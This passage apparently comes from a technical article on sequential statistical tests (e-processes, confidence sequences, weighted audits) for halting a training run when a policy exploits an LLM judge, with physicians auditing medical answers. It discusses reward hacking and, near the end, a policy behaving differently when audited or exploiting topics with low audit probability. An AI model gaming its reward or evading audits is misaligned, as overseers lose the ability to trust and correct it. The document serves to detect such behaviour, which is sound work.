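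Rejecting the every-iteration null can also mean less than it seems to. In an example from Choe and Ramdas, one forecaster is slightly better every Sunday and much worse on all other days. A powerful test will correctly reject the claim that this forecaster is never better, but the result is misleading. Suppose, similarly, that every seventh iteration trains on questions about drug doses, where the judge overrates answers by 0.25, and that the gap is zero in all other iterations. The average gap is about 0.036, within a tolerance of 0.05. A developer who notices the pattern and bets only on the drug-dose iterations will still eventually reject the null and halt the run. Such a rejection would be the wrong basis for ranking forecasters, but halting may well be right here because the policy is learning from a judge that is badly wrong about doses.

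### Testing the running average

The same product does not control false halts under the running-average null if the bets change during the run. Suppose that in the 71-audit example, with a tolerance of 0.05, the gap is zero for 400 audits, rises to 0.20 for 130 audits, and then returns to zero. The running average peaks at about 0.049, so this null is true throughout. But if the developer bets nothing for the first 400 audits and 0.5 afterwards, she will halt within the next 130 in nearly nine runs out of ten.

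The cause is easiest to see by dividing each factor by its own mean, 1 + λ_i(Δ_i - ε), where Δ_i here stands for the gap of the policy that audit i samples. The result is a test martingale, which reaches 1/α with probability at most α. Wealth equals this martingale times the product of the means. Since log(1 + x) is never more than x, that product is at most

exp[λ_1(Δ_1 - ε) + ... + λ_n(Δ_n - ε)].

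If all the bets equal one constant λ, the exponent is λn times the running average's excess over ε. It is zero or negative under the null, so wealth never exceeds the martingale and the error guarantee holds. If the bets vary, the exponent weights each gap by the size of its bet, so it can be large and positive even when the plain average is within tolerance.

A constant bet chosen in advance is therefore enough to test one tolerance, as is a fixed mixture of constant bets. To put an interval around the running average, statisticians usually use an empirical Bernstein construction, which Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, developed for general use. Choe and Ramdas turn it into an e-process for a running average. For gaps between -1 and 1 it becomes

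E_n(λ) = exp[λ × sum of (D_i - ε) - ψ(λ) × V_n],

where V_n is the sum of (D_i - γ_i)², and

ψ(λ) = [-log(1 - 2λ) - 2λ]/4, for λ between 0 and 1/2.

The number γ_i is a prediction of D_i from earlier audits, usually their average. The first term in the exponent grows when the audited gaps exceed the tolerance, and the second subtracts a correction for their variability. Because λ is the same for every audit, the true gaps enter only through their sum. As with constant bets, the developer can average over many values of λ instead of guessing the best one. Choe and Ramdas weight the values by a gamma distribution, which makes the average quick to compute.

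Repeating the test for every candidate average gives an interval centred on the mean audited gap, with a half-width that depends on V_n. In the running example, the half-width after 400 audits is again about 0.06. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) gives a version that needs no numerical search and tracks a changing mean. For samples of up to about a million, it was the tightest closed-form version its authors had found.

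*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) compares the two sequences in a simulation where the mean changes abruptly at observation 1,000. The betting sequence was tight before the change but then failed to cover the running average, while the empirical Bernstein sequence is valid however the mean changes. The empirical Bernstein sequence seems to sacrifice little tightness for this validity. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) compared the two lower bounds on data with a constant mean, and betting was generally tighter only for small samples.

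Choe and Ramdas applied their sequence to 25,165 baseball games, comparing forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds. The 95% sequence showed the odds forecasting better on average from about game 10,000 onwards. Averages over the whole run are useful for choosing between forecasters, but they are slow to reflect the current policy, which is usually what a developer needs to know about.

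The average also depends on how she spreads her audits. With ten per iteration, the average over audits equals the average over iterations. If she orders fifty extra audits after a bad week, the iterations from that week count more. To weight the iterations equally, she can average the gaps within each iteration and treat that average as one observation.

### Measuring growth from a baseline

The baseline null suits a developer who cares only about growth in the gap, but Δ_0 is unknown, so she has to estimate it from audits.

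Podkopaev and Ramdas solve the same problem for a deployed classifier, testing whether its error rate has risen by more than a tolerance since its original evaluation. Their rule has three steps when adapted to the gap.

1. Audit the starting policy a planned number of times, and compute an upper bound U_0 on Δ_0 that fails with probability at most α_0.
2. During training, compute a lower bound L_t on the running average that fails at any time with probability at most α_1.
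3. Halt when L_t > U_0 + ε.

The two error levels, α_0 and α_1, add up to α and are usually equal. If both bounds hold and the null is true, then L_t ≤ Δ̄_t ≤ Δ_0 + ε ≤ U_0 + ε, and the rule does not halt. A false halt therefore requires at least one bound to fail, which has probability at most α. The upper bound U_0 can be an ordinary fixed-sample bound if the developer computes it once, at the planned sample size. It can also be a betting bound, because the starting policy is frozen.

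Training audits do not reduce uncertainty about the baseline. Suppose 400 baseline audits give an average gap of 0.08 and an upper bound U_0 of 0.12. With ε at 0.05, the lower bound during training has to exceed 0.17. After 400 training audits, this requires an average audited gap of about 0.23, although the null allows a gap of at most 0.13 if the baseline estimate is accurate. By the end of the run, after 4,000 audits, the required average falls to about 0.19. Further training audits cannot bring it below 0.17, but 1,600 baseline audits would reduce U_0 to about 0.10. A developer who plans to use this rule should therefore collect many baseline audits.

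In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas changed the mix of cases every 200 observations until the classifier's average error had risen too far. The test consistently detected the increase. In another experiment, they fed distorted images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest distortion to a person. Their formal set-up assumes independent observations, which does not fit a policy trained on its own earlier responses. The developer can use the version by Choe and Ramdas for L_t, since it removes that assumption.

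A second way to get a baseline is to reweight the training audits. The methods in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* use data from other policies to estimate how one policy would perform, even if those other policies changed in response to earlier data. They weight each observation by its probability under the policy of interest divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. Taking the starting policy as the policy of interest would estimate Δ_0 without separate baseline audits. The paper also gives an e-process for the running average of the difference between two policies.

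The weights are unstable for language models. If the starting policy gave each of an answer's 300 tokens a probability 1% higher than the current policy does, the answer's weight would be about 20. The method doesn't require a known upper bound on the weights, but its intervals widen as the variance of the weights grows. It is probably practical only for short answers or policies that have barely changed.

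The developer also cannot use these results to judge the current policy by reweighting old audits that helped to train it. The weights would depend on data collected after those audits, so they would not be predictable. The approach works better for policies fixed in advance. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses the same confidence sequences to find the best policy in a set of candidates.

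### How a quiet period delays the alarm

Suppose the gap is zero for 400 audits and then jumps to 0.30. After k more audits, the running average is 0.30k/(400 + k), which reaches a tolerance of 0.05 at k = 80. Those 80 audits span eight iterations, during which the policy trains on a judge that overrates it by six times the tolerance while the running-average null is still true. A test of that null should not halt during this period, even if there is strong evidence of the jump.

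Sampling error adds to the delay. Suppose the judge and physician agree on all 400 early answers and the developer always bets 0.5. Each audit multiplies her wealth by 1 - 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.975, so after 400 audits it has fallen to about e^(-10), or 0.00004. If the gap then rises to 0.20, with the probabilities from the 71-audit example, log-wealth must rise by about 13 instead of 3. At 0.042 per audit, the halt takes about 310 more audits instead of 71.

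Adaptive bets avoid the early losses, but how much time they save depends on which audits are used to set them. Under the earlier rule, based on the estimated mean m̂ and variance ŝ² of past gaps, the developer bets nothing while m̂ is below the tolerance, so wealth stays near 1 during the quiet period. But if m̂ is the average over all earlier audits, it does not pass 0.05 until about 133 audits after the change, and the first bets are tiny. If m̂ and ŝ² come from only the latest 50 audits, betting starts about a dozen audits after the change. However, estimates from 50 audits are noisy, so in a quiet period with some disagreements the developer will sometimes bet on chance fluctuations and lose a little.

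The table gives rough calculations for a rise from 0 to 0.20 after 400 audits without disagreement, with a tolerance of 0.05 and an error level of 5%.

| Method | Audits from the change to a halt | Valid for the every-iteration null | Valid for the running-average null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet of 0.5, by luck starting at the change | 71 | Yes | No |
| Bets set from the latest 50 audits | 100 | Yes | No |
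| New test every iteration, sharing the error level | 175 | Yes | No |
| Bets set from all earlier audits | 280 | Yes | No |
| Constant bet of 0.5 throughout | 310 | Yes | Yes |
| Empirical Bernstein with λ = 0.2 | 315 | Yes | Yes |

The every-iteration null, with bets based on recent audits, seems the better choice for deciding when to halt a training run. The developer rarely has a reason to let 40 good iterations offset a bad policy at iteration 50. The running average is more useful for describing the run as a whole, and she can report its confidence sequence alongside the test.

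### Restarting the test

Instead of adjusting the bets, the developer can start a new test at regular intervals, so that one always starts shortly before any change. But if each test has the full error level of 5%, the chance of at least one false halt grows with every restart.

Engineers who monitor factories or power networks often accept this and control the average run length, the expected time until the first false alarm. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, start a new e-process at every observation and raise an alarm when the sum of the e-processes reaches 1/α. The average run length is then at least 1/α observations. That suits a monitor that runs for years and whose false alarms do little harm. At a threshold of 20, it guarantees only that the first false alarm comes after an average of at least 20 audits, which is two iterations of training. When Shin and colleagues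 test for improvement in a basketball team's results, they set the threshold at 1,000, which corresponds to more than ten seasons of games.

They also describe how to recover the stronger guarantee. The developer gives each new test a share of the starting money, with shares adding up to at most 1, and halts when the total wealth reaches 1/α. The probability of ever halting falsely is then at most α. With 400 iterations and α = 0.05, each test could start with 1/400, and would have to grow by a factor of 8,000 to reach the threshold by itself. A test that begins at the change takes about 213 audits to do this. Wealth from the tests that start just before and after it reduces the number of audits needed to about 175.

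If the length of the run isn't fixed in advance, the shares have to shrink from one test to the next. Podkopaev and Ramdas discuss shares proportional to 1/i² for ordinary tests repeated without limit. The same sequence works here, with a share of 6/(π²i²) for the i-th test. A change at iteration 40 then takes roughly 215 audits to detect, and a change at iteration 400 takes about 320. Shin and colleagues note that under the stronger guarantee, the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

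Restarts can also detect a change from an unknown starting level, without a baseline sample. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) first consider a simpler method that uses a single confidence sequence and raises an alarm when two of its intervals fail to overlap. This keeps the probability of any false alarm below α, but the detection delay grows roughly with the square root of the time before the change. Their main method adds a second sequence at each step, computed backwards from the newest observation, and raises an alarm when the forward and backward intervals fail to overlap. Its expected delay doesn't depend on the time before the change, provided that was long enough to estimate the old mean. The delay scales with one over the square of the change, so a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

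The method again guarantees an average run length of at least 1/(2α) - 3/2 observations. With α at 5% that is 8.5, and even at 0.1% it is about 500, an eighth of the audits in the running case. The method also reacts to any change, including a harmless one, unless the developer restricts it to increases. It would be odd to halt an expensive run because of an alarm alone, but an alarm could reasonably prompt extra audits.

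### After a halt

A halt under the every-iteration null is evidence that some policy in the run exceeded the tolerance, though not necessarily the current one. The obvious next step is to freeze the current policy and audit it further. A new test that uses only these further audits concerns a single gap, so all the methods for a frozen policy apply, including the betting interval.

If the new audits suggest a false alarm, the developer may want to resume training. The old test has already rejected, so it cannot cover the rest of the run. She can start a new test with wealth of 1, but if each test has an error level of 5%, the chance of a false halt across two tests can reach 10%. To keep the total at 5%, she has to divide it among the tests before the run. The 1/i² rule would give about 3.0% to the first test, 0.8% to the second and 0.3% to the third, for wealth thresholds of about 33, 132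 and 296. In the 71-audit example, reaching the first threshold takes about 83 audits and the second about 116, so providing for one restart adds only about 12 audits to the first test.

More often she will change something first. If she returns to an earlier checkpoint, the past data determine which policy comes next, and a new test on fresh audits is valid. If she chose that checkpoint because its old audits looked good, those audits are a poor guide to its gap. If she decides a tolerance of 0.05 was too strict, she can set a new one for future audits, but she cannot apply it to the old audits to withdraw the halt.

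Retraining the judge changes J and therefore every gap. Wealth earned against the old judge is not evidence about the new one, and the developer needs to measure the baseline again. Having the new judge rescore answers that physicians have already audited can save money, but if the judge was trained on those answers, it will probably agree with the physicians more closely on them than on new answers, and the measured gap will be too small. Audited answers kept out of the judge's training can give a useful first estimate, but the new run still needs its own audits because its policies will move towards whatever errors the new judge makes.

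Whether successive judges should share one error level depends on the claim the developer wants to make. If she treats each judge as a separate project, a 5% error level for each is reasonable, and with twenty accurate judges she should expect up to one false halt on average. If she promises management at most a 5% chance of any false halt this year, all the tests have to share that 5%.

### Several runs and several criteria

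Suppose four training runs use the same judge, prompts and physicians, so their tests are dependent in ways that are hard to model. Whatever the dependence, the developer can average the wealth from the four runs, just as for several betting strategies in one run, and reject the joint null that all four are within tolerance when the average reaches 20. According to *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020), essentially no other symmetric way of combining arbitrarily dependent e-values does better than the arithmetic mean. P-values are much harder to combine under arbitrary dependence.

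The alternative is to divide the error level among the four runs, so that each has 1.25% and needs a wealth of 80. If the wealths are 50, 25, 8 and 1, no run reaches 80, but their average is 21, which is above the 20 needed to reject the joint null. Averaging rejects whenever dividing does, because wealth is never negative and so a single wealth of at least 80 makes the average at least 20. Dividing, however, identifies which run to stop. If only the average rejects, the developer knows that at least one run is probably over the tolerance but needs more audits to find out which.

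Multiplying the wealths is more powerful than averaging them if every run has the same problem, but *E-values* (2019) explains that the e-values must be independent or sequential. They are sequential if each has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier results, as when one run starts after another and has its own audits. Multiplication is a poor choice if only one run is exploiting the judge. For example, if that run has a wealth of 1,000 and another run has 0.00004, the product is 0.04, while the average is 500.

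Rubric criteria raise the same issue within one run. A judge might score accuracy, completeness and safety separately, while training maximizes a weighted sum of the scores. Testing only the gap in the sum can hide errors that cancel, for example if the judge overrates completeness by 0.2 and underrates safety warnings by the same amount. The developer can instead run one test per criterion, each with its own tolerance, on the same audited answers. She can split a 5% error level unequally, for example by giving 3% to safety and dividing the other 2% among the rest.

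The number of audits grows slowly as criteria are added, because it depends on the logarithm of the threshold. With ten equally weighted criteria, each test must reach a wealth of 200, and the halt takes about 125 audits instead of 71. With a hundred criteria, it would take about 180. Physicians' time is likely to be the tighter limit, since each criterion requires another human score for every audited answer.

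## How the audit sample must be drawn

A developer will want to spend her physicians' time on the answers most likely to reveal a problem, such as those the judge scored highest. The tests so far do not allow this, because they assume that every response has the same chance of an audit. The proof behind them needs something weaker, though. Given everything that happened earlier in the run, the value she bets on must have the target gap as its mean:

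E[Z_i | past] = Δ_t,

where Z_i is the value for observation i, and t is the iteration it comes from. If all responses have the same chance of an audit, the audited gap D_i meets this condition as it stands. If the chances differ, a weighted version of D_i can still meet it.

### Weighting by known probabilities

The developer sets an audit probability q for each response. She may do so after seeing the prompt, the answer and the judge score, and she may use anything learned earlier in the run. A random number generator then decides whether the response goes to a physician. With A equal to 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, she records

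Z = A × D / q.

Once a response and the score a physician would give it are fixed, only the audit draw is random. Z equals D/q if the response is audited, which happens with probability q, and zero otherwise, so its mean is q × D/q = D. Averaging over all the responses the policy could produce gives E[Z | past] = Δ_t, as required. Statisticians call this division by q inverse-probability weighting. An audited response that had a 5% chance of being selected represents twenty similar responses, so its gap counts twenty times.

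The derivation fails if q is wrong, so she has to log it when she makes the draw. It also fails if the draw depends on the unseen human score in some way that q does not capture. Suppose a colleague skims the answers and forwards the ones that look wrong to him. His impression is related to the physician's score, and nobody knows the probability that he forwards a given answer. To fix this, he can record his impression as a flag, and she can set q from the flag and use a random number generator to make the draw.

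Finally, q must be positive for every kind of response, because no weight can make up for responses that nobody audits. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where q can safely be zero. It compares four configurations of a support-routing system, each a combination of a model and a prompt, on 385 customer queries. All four gave the same answer on 338 queries, so labeling those could not change the ranking, and sampling only the other 47 cut the average number of labels from 222 to 28. A developer measuring one policy's gap cannot exclude responses this way, because she cannot tell in advance where the judge and the physician agree.

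She must fix the bet λ earlier than q, before the policy produces the response. Once she knows the judge scored an answer 0.98, the expected gap is the average gap for answers scored 0.98, which may exceed ε even if the overall gap does not. If she raised her bets on such answers, she would make money even if the null hypothesis were true.

Suppose the judge overrates the highest-scored tenth of responses by 0.5 and scores the rest correctly, so the true gap is 0.05. A developer who audits only the top tenth will estimate the gap at 0.5, ten times its true value. Suppose she instead audits each response in the top tenth with probability q = 0.5 and each of the others with q = 0.05. For 1,000 responses, the expected results are as follows.

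| Group | Responses | Audits | Gap | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scored tenth | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 2 | 50 |
| Others | 900 | 45 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The plain average of the 95 audited gaps is 0.26, still far too high. Dividing the weighted total by all 1,000 responses gives 0.05.

### What the weights cost

Unaudited responses now count as zeros, so the developer places one bet per response instead of one per audit. Z can be as low as -20 if a physician gives full marks to an answer that the judge scored zero. This lowers the limit on the developer's bets from 1/(1 + ε) to 1/(20 + ε), or about 0.05.

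A low limit does little harm when all the weights are equal. If she audits every response with probability q = 0.1, each audited gap has a weight of 10 and her bets shrink by a factor of ten. In the 71-audit example, the expected number of audits rises only to about 72. Unequal weights do more harm. In the top-tenth example, her bets have to be small enough to allow for a weight of 20, but all the evidence comes from gaps with a weight of 2.

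The table shows the effect for a tolerance of 0.02 and an error level of 5%, assuming she always makes the largest permitted bet. All three plans audit about 9.5% of responses.

| q for the top tenth | q for the others | Largest weight | Largest bet | Approximate audits to a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 0.095 | 10.5 | 0.095 | 146 |
| 0.25 | 0.078 | 12.8 | 0.078 | 138 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.050 | 198 |

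The most targeted plan is the slowest, although over half its audits go to answers with errors. It would need only about 28 audits if the answers with a low probability of being audited did not limit the developer's bets. So a developer who plans to bet on weighted audits should probably target them mildly.

Targeting also works only if she is right about where the judge errs. If all the errors are in the top tenth, the plan with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05 reduces the variance of Z by a factor of 5.5 compared with uniform audits. But if 2.5% of the other responses have gaps of 1 or -1 that cancel on average, the advantage disappears, because each of those errors is multiplied by 20 when an audit finds it. Making the audit probability about three times as high for the top tenth as for the rest would then give a variance 22% lower than either plan. This ratio follows from Jerzy Neyman's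 1934 rule for dividing a sample among groups, which here makes q proportional to the square root of the mean squared gap among similar responses.

She has to estimate those mean squares from earlier audits, and the estimates are poor at first. Ao and colleagues simulated two equally common kinds of case, one with five times the residual variance of the other. Neyman's rule saved 21% of the total cost with the true variances and 8% with variances estimated during the run. In another of their simulations, the rule with estimated variances halved the cost.

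### Selective audits without the weights, and PP-LUCB

Ao and colleagues prove that selective audits without weights can mislead even if the number of audits grows without limit. In their counterexample, judge scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and humans audit every case scored above 0.5 but only a small share of the rest, say a tenth. Configuration A's human scores always equal its judge scores, so their mean is 0.5. Configuration B's human score is 1 when the judge score is at most 0.5, and 1 minus the judge score otherwise. The mean is 0.625, so B is better. But the averages of the audited human scores converge to 0.70 for A and 0.32 for B. A developer who averaged B's audited gaps would conclude that the judge overrates B by 0.39 on average, when it underrates B by 0.125.

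The corrected procedure, PP-LUCB (Prediction-Powered Lower and Upper Confidence Bound), searches for the best of several configurations. In each round it evaluates the current leader and the rival with the highest upper confidence limit. The judge scores each new case, then the procedure sets an audit probability above a fixed minimum and randomly selects the case for human scoring with that probability. The estimate for a configuration is its average judge score plus a weighted average of the human score minus the judge score. The second term estimates the negative of the gap, so the procedure also produces a confidence sequence for the gap of each frozen configuration. It stops when the leader's lower limit exceeds every rival's upper limit, and the chance of stopping with the wrong choice is at most the chosen error level.

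In the best-known result, from the March 2026 version of the paper, Ao and colleagues used PP-LUCB to choose among three configurations that sort customer support tickets into five priority levels. All three were about 85% accurate, but the score also penalized long outputs, so the best configuration scored 0.85 and the next 0.68. PP-LUCB chose the best configuration in all 40 trials, with audits of 10% of cases and at most 200 evaluations per trial.

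The paper attributes this success to confidence sequences that separated the leader from its rivals, but its own formula makes that implausible. Even if one configuration had received all 200 evaluations and the smallest audit probability had been as high as 10%, the half-width for the gap would have been about 3.2, on a scale from -1 to 1. The procedure more likely reached its limit of 200 evaluations and returned the configuration with the best estimate. The trials therefore show that the weighted estimates identified the right configuration when the top two differed clearly, but they give little evidence of how soon the procedure can stop with its guarantee. With six language models of more similar quality, the procedure found the best one in only 32% of 40 trials. In the November version, coverage held in all 1,000 simulated runs, but none had stopped after 2,000 rounds.

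The intervals are wide because the formula, like Hoeffding's, uses only the range of the values. With a smallest audit probability of 0.1, it allows for a variance of 100 per evaluation. But if D has a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, and every response has a 10% chance of an audit, the actual variance of Z is about 0.9. Switching to betting or the empirical Bernstein construction therefore matters even more for weighted audits than for unweighted ones.

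### Auditing a finite batch

At the end of an iteration, the developer has a finite batch of responses, say 400, and samples from it without replacement for the audit. If the responses are independent draws from the policy and she chooses among them uniformly at random, the audited responses are also independent draws from the policy, so sampling without replacement doesn't affect a test about the policy.

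It does matter if she wants the average gap of the batch itself, perhaps because those 400 responses are the ones that trained the policy, or because they form a fixed test set. Each audit changes what is left. If the first audits find large gaps, the remaining responses must have a lower average than the whole batch. To allow for this, she adjusts the value she bets against. If the average for a batch of N responses were m, the responses left after n audits would have to average

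(N × m - sum of the n audited gaps) / (N - n),

and she bets on the next audited gap against this number instead of m. Her wealth is then a test martingale when m is the true batch average.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2021) developed several confidence sequences for this setting in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*. They treat the N values as fixed, so only the order of the audits is random. The responses need not be independent, and the interval shrinks to a single point once she has audited the whole batch. In one of their examples, an urn holds 650 green and 350 red balls. After 61 draws, the confidence sequence showed that most of the balls were green, and after 260 it showed that more than 550 were.

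Sampling from a finite batch noticeably reduces the standard error only when the sample is a sizeable share of the batch. Compared with auditing the same number of responses from an unlimited population, the reduction is about 1% for 10 of 400 responses and 29% for 200 of 400. For audits that sort responses into categories such as overrated, fair and underrated, *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (Ryu and Wornell, 2024) offers a confidence sequence that is provably tighter than the earlier one.

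Election auditors already use methods of this kind, with every ballot counting equally. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends them to company accounts, where a large transaction matters more than a small one. Suppose transaction i makes up a share w_i of the total reported value, and a fraction f_i of its value is misstated. The auditor wants to estimate the sum of w_i × f_i. She draws the next transaction from those she has not yet examined, choosing i with probability r_i, and records w_i × f_i / r_i. The mean of the recorded number is the sum of w_i × f_i over the transactions that remained before the draw, so she can bet as before. She may change the probabilities after each audit.

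Each draw in this scheme leads to exactly one audit, so the data contain no zeros for unaudited items. If the auditor draws transactions in proportion to their value, all the weights are equal and none exceeds 1, which keeps the permitted bets large. She can also draw in proportion to value times an AI system's prediction of the misstatement, but a prediction near zero for a badly misstated transaction then produces a very large weight. For a batch of model responses, w_i could be the share of real users' questions that prompt i represents. She would first rescale the gap D to (D + 1)/2, because D can be negative, unlike a misstated fraction.

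### Auditors who hunt for failures

Some auditors do not sample from known probabilities. They try a kind of prompt, see what fails, and look for similar failures. Such audits cannot estimate the average gap, but Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) show in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that these audits can test two other claims, which they call the model's null and the auditor's null.

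The null hypothesis for the model is that every group of cases larger than a minimum size meets a required average score. Before each audit, the auditor uses everything seen so far to pick one of these groups, then draws a case from it at random. If the null is true, any group the auditor picks meets the requirement, so every bet on a shortfall is fair or unfavourable. The usual threshold of 1/α therefore applies, and no weights are needed.

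For the gap, the claim being tested is that no sizeable group of responses has a mean gap above ε. In the top-tenth example with a tolerance of 0.05, an auditor who suspects high-scored answers and bets 0.5 on each would reject this claim after 15 audits. The average gap over all responses is exactly 0.05, which does not exceed the tolerance, so the same 15 audits would cause a false halt if the developer had defined the halt by the average. The developer should keep audits of suspected answers in a separate test from audits used to test the average gap.

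Failing to reject the model's null does not show that the model is sound, because the auditor may not have sampled the groups where it fails. Zhou and colleagues therefore add the auditor's null, which is that by the end of a fixed audit budget the auditor will have found a failing group and will keep sampling from failing groups. Evidence against this null means that the model has passed this particular audit. They prove that no anytime-valid test can usefully reject the auditor's null before the budget runs out, because the auditor could still find a failure later. Until then, the test's power cannot exceed its error level. Once the budget runs out, both tests can use the threshold 1/α without dividing the error level between them, because at most one of the two nulls is true.

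How much a passed audit shows depends on the auditor's sampling strategy. As the budget grows, the two nulls become exact opposites only if the strategy is certain to find a failing group whenever one exists. In experiments with science questions and planted failures, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed faulty models. An adaptive auditor detected more of the failures, and an auditor given the failing group in advance needed only 15 to 25 observations. Zhou and colleagues also audited a language model that extracted social information from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor concentrated its sampling on the weak categories without being told which they were.

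### How the condition breaks during training

If the developer audits several answers to one prompt, the expected gap of the second answer is no longer Δ_t after the first audit, because a judge that overrates one answer to a difficult question will probably overrate others too. Suppose the judge overrates all answers to one prompt in ten by a full point and is right about the rest, so the gap equals a tolerance of 0.10. In each iteration the developer audits ten answers to a single prompt and bets 0.5 on each. Ten overrated answers multiply her wealth by about 41 (1.45^10), and ten correctly rated answers multiply it by about 0.6. She will halt if the judge overrates the answers to either of the first two prompts, so the chance of a false halt is 19% after two iterations.

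The auditor can fix this by averaging the audited gaps for each prompt and betting once on the average. In this example, the ten audits then provide no more information than one would. If gaps for the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, ten audits provide as much information as 10/(1 + 9ρ) independent ones, which is 2.7 if ρ is 0.3. It's better to audit one answer to each of ten prompts. Clustering does no harm when the target is the average of a fixed batch and she samples responses from it uniformly.

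A developer may prefer to audit the same 100 prompts in every iteration because physicians already know the cases, but the audits then measure the gap only on that panel of prompts. If the mean gap varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, the panel's average will typically be off by about 0.02, and further iterations will not reduce this error. The panel can also become less representative over time, particularly if the audited answers enter the training data of the policy or the judge. To test Δ_t, she should draw new prompts each time. A fixed panel is still useful for tracking change, since differences between prompts largely cancel when she compares two policies on the same questions. She should then state that the result applies to the panel.

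Physicians may return easy cases within an hour and take days over answers they find doubtful. If the developer updates her wealth as labels arrive, she is using a sample skewed toward easy cases. She can avoid this by fixing each bet when she sends the response out, then multiplying her wealth by the results in the order of the requests, waiting whenever the next label is missing. The test remains valid but may lag by a few days.

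When some audit labels are late, Ao and colleagues use the labels that have arrived and widen the interval. If P audits are pending after N evaluations, they add P/(q_min × N) to the half-width, where q_min is the smallest audit probability. With ten audits pending and q_min at 0.1, the addition is 0.5 after 200 evaluations and 0.025 after 4,000, so the method suits long runs better than short ones. In 60 trials with delayed labels, their procedure always chose the better of two models, and the median delay in stopping was at most three rounds. These trials were an easy test, though, because one model was right nearly every time and the other about 7% of the time.

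When some labels never arrive, dropping those cases is safe only if the reason they are missing is unrelated to the gap. A physician who skips confusing answers is probably skipping many that the judge overrated. For the halting test, the developer can assume that each missing human score would have been 1 and enter D = J - 1. This can only make a halt less likely, so the error guarantee holds. For the test that the gap is below tolerance, she assumes a score of 0 and enters D = J. If 5% of labels are missing, the average gaps under the two assumptions differ by 0.05, which may be as large as the tolerance. It would then be worth paying a second physician to score a random half of the missing cases and giving those cases double weight.

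A preference shared by the physicians biases the average audited gap, whereas random disagreement among them only delays the alarm. Suppose the judge overrates confident-sounding answers by 0.15 on average, and physicians overrate the same answers by 0.08. The audited gap is then 0.07, which is within a tolerance of 0.10 even though the judge's true error is 0.15. More audits by the same physicians would only narrow the interval around 0.07. Ao and colleagues treat audited scores as the truth and leave such preferences to future research.

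The developer can hide the judge's score from the physicians and assign answers to them at random, so that a lenient reviewer does not get all the difficult cases. To measure a bias all the physicians share, she needs a more reliable standard, such as a panel that checks each factual statement against references. Applying that standard to a random subsample gives an upper limit on the physicians' bias, which she can add to the upper limit on the gap if she divides the error level between the two. Physicians may also become more lenient during a long run. Mixing in answers from earlier iterations would reveal this, as long as the physicians don't recognize them.

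The audited responses have to come from the same distribution as the unaudited ones, and they won't if the policy behaves differently when audited. During training, this is easy to prevent by drawing the audit sample after the policy has answered, so that nothing in the prompt can reveal whether a physician will read the answer. The problem arises when audits use a separate evaluation run or a separate set of prompts with a recognizable format. A policy could also learn that some topics are audited more often than others and exploit the judge mainly where the audit probability q is low. Weighted audits still give the right average, but the evidence comes from a few heavily weighted observations, so the alarm is slow. A higher minimum for q reduces the delay.

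**Training prompts that differ from deployment.** Suppose drug-dose questions make up 5% of training prompts and 20% of patients' questions, and the gap is 0.25 on those questions and 0.02 on all others. The average gap is then 0.03 in training, which is within a tolerance of 0.05, but 0.07 in deployment, which exceeds it. The developer can correct the average by giving each drug-dose audit a weight of 4 and every other audit a weight of 0.84, which limits her bets to about a quarter of the usual maximum. This correction assumes that the policy behaves the same way on a given kind of question in both settings, and that every kind of question patients ask also occurs in training. If either assumption is doubtful, she has to audit answers to real or realistic patient questions. The gap on training prompts is still relevant to the decision to halt training, because the policy learns from its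 answers to those prompts.

### When exploitation is rare

Even a properly drawn sample can miss an exploit that appears in one response in a thousand. If each such response has a gap of 1, they add only 0.001 to the mean gap, so a test of that mean will not detect them. The developer can instead count the audited responses in which the policy clearly exploited the judge.

If the failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent audits is (1 - r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on r of about 3/n. An auditor can get the same limit by betting. To test whether the rate is at least r, she bets all her money on each audit being clean, and each clean audit multiplies her wealth by 1/(1 - r). Her wealth reaches 20 times its starting value after about 3/r clean audits, so she can check after every audit without needing a larger sample. But a single failure takes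 all her money. If she instead spreads her starting money evenly over bets suited to every possible failure rate, she can survive some failures, but her upper limits are higher.

| Audits without a failure | Upper limit if all the money is on no failures | Upper limit if the money is spread |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 7.3% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 2.2% |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 0.28% |

Suppose the policy produces 400 responses per iteration and the developer audits ten of them. After 400 iterations with no failures in 4,000 audits, the lower of the two limits still allows about 120 exploits among the 160,000 responses. After 40 iterations with no failures in 400 audits, it also allows about 120, among 16,000 responses. The number depends only on the share of responses she audits. It is about 3 divided by that share, which is 2.5% here, and 3/0.025 is 120.

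These calculations treat r as constant, but training tends to make a successful exploit more common. If an exploit starts in 0.1% of responses and doubles in frequency every 20 iterations, ten random audits per iteration have a 95% chance of finding it by about iteration 70, when its frequency is around 1.1%. Random audits are therefore more useful against exploits that spread than against those that remain rare, although a rare exploit may still matter if a single bad answer can injure a patient.

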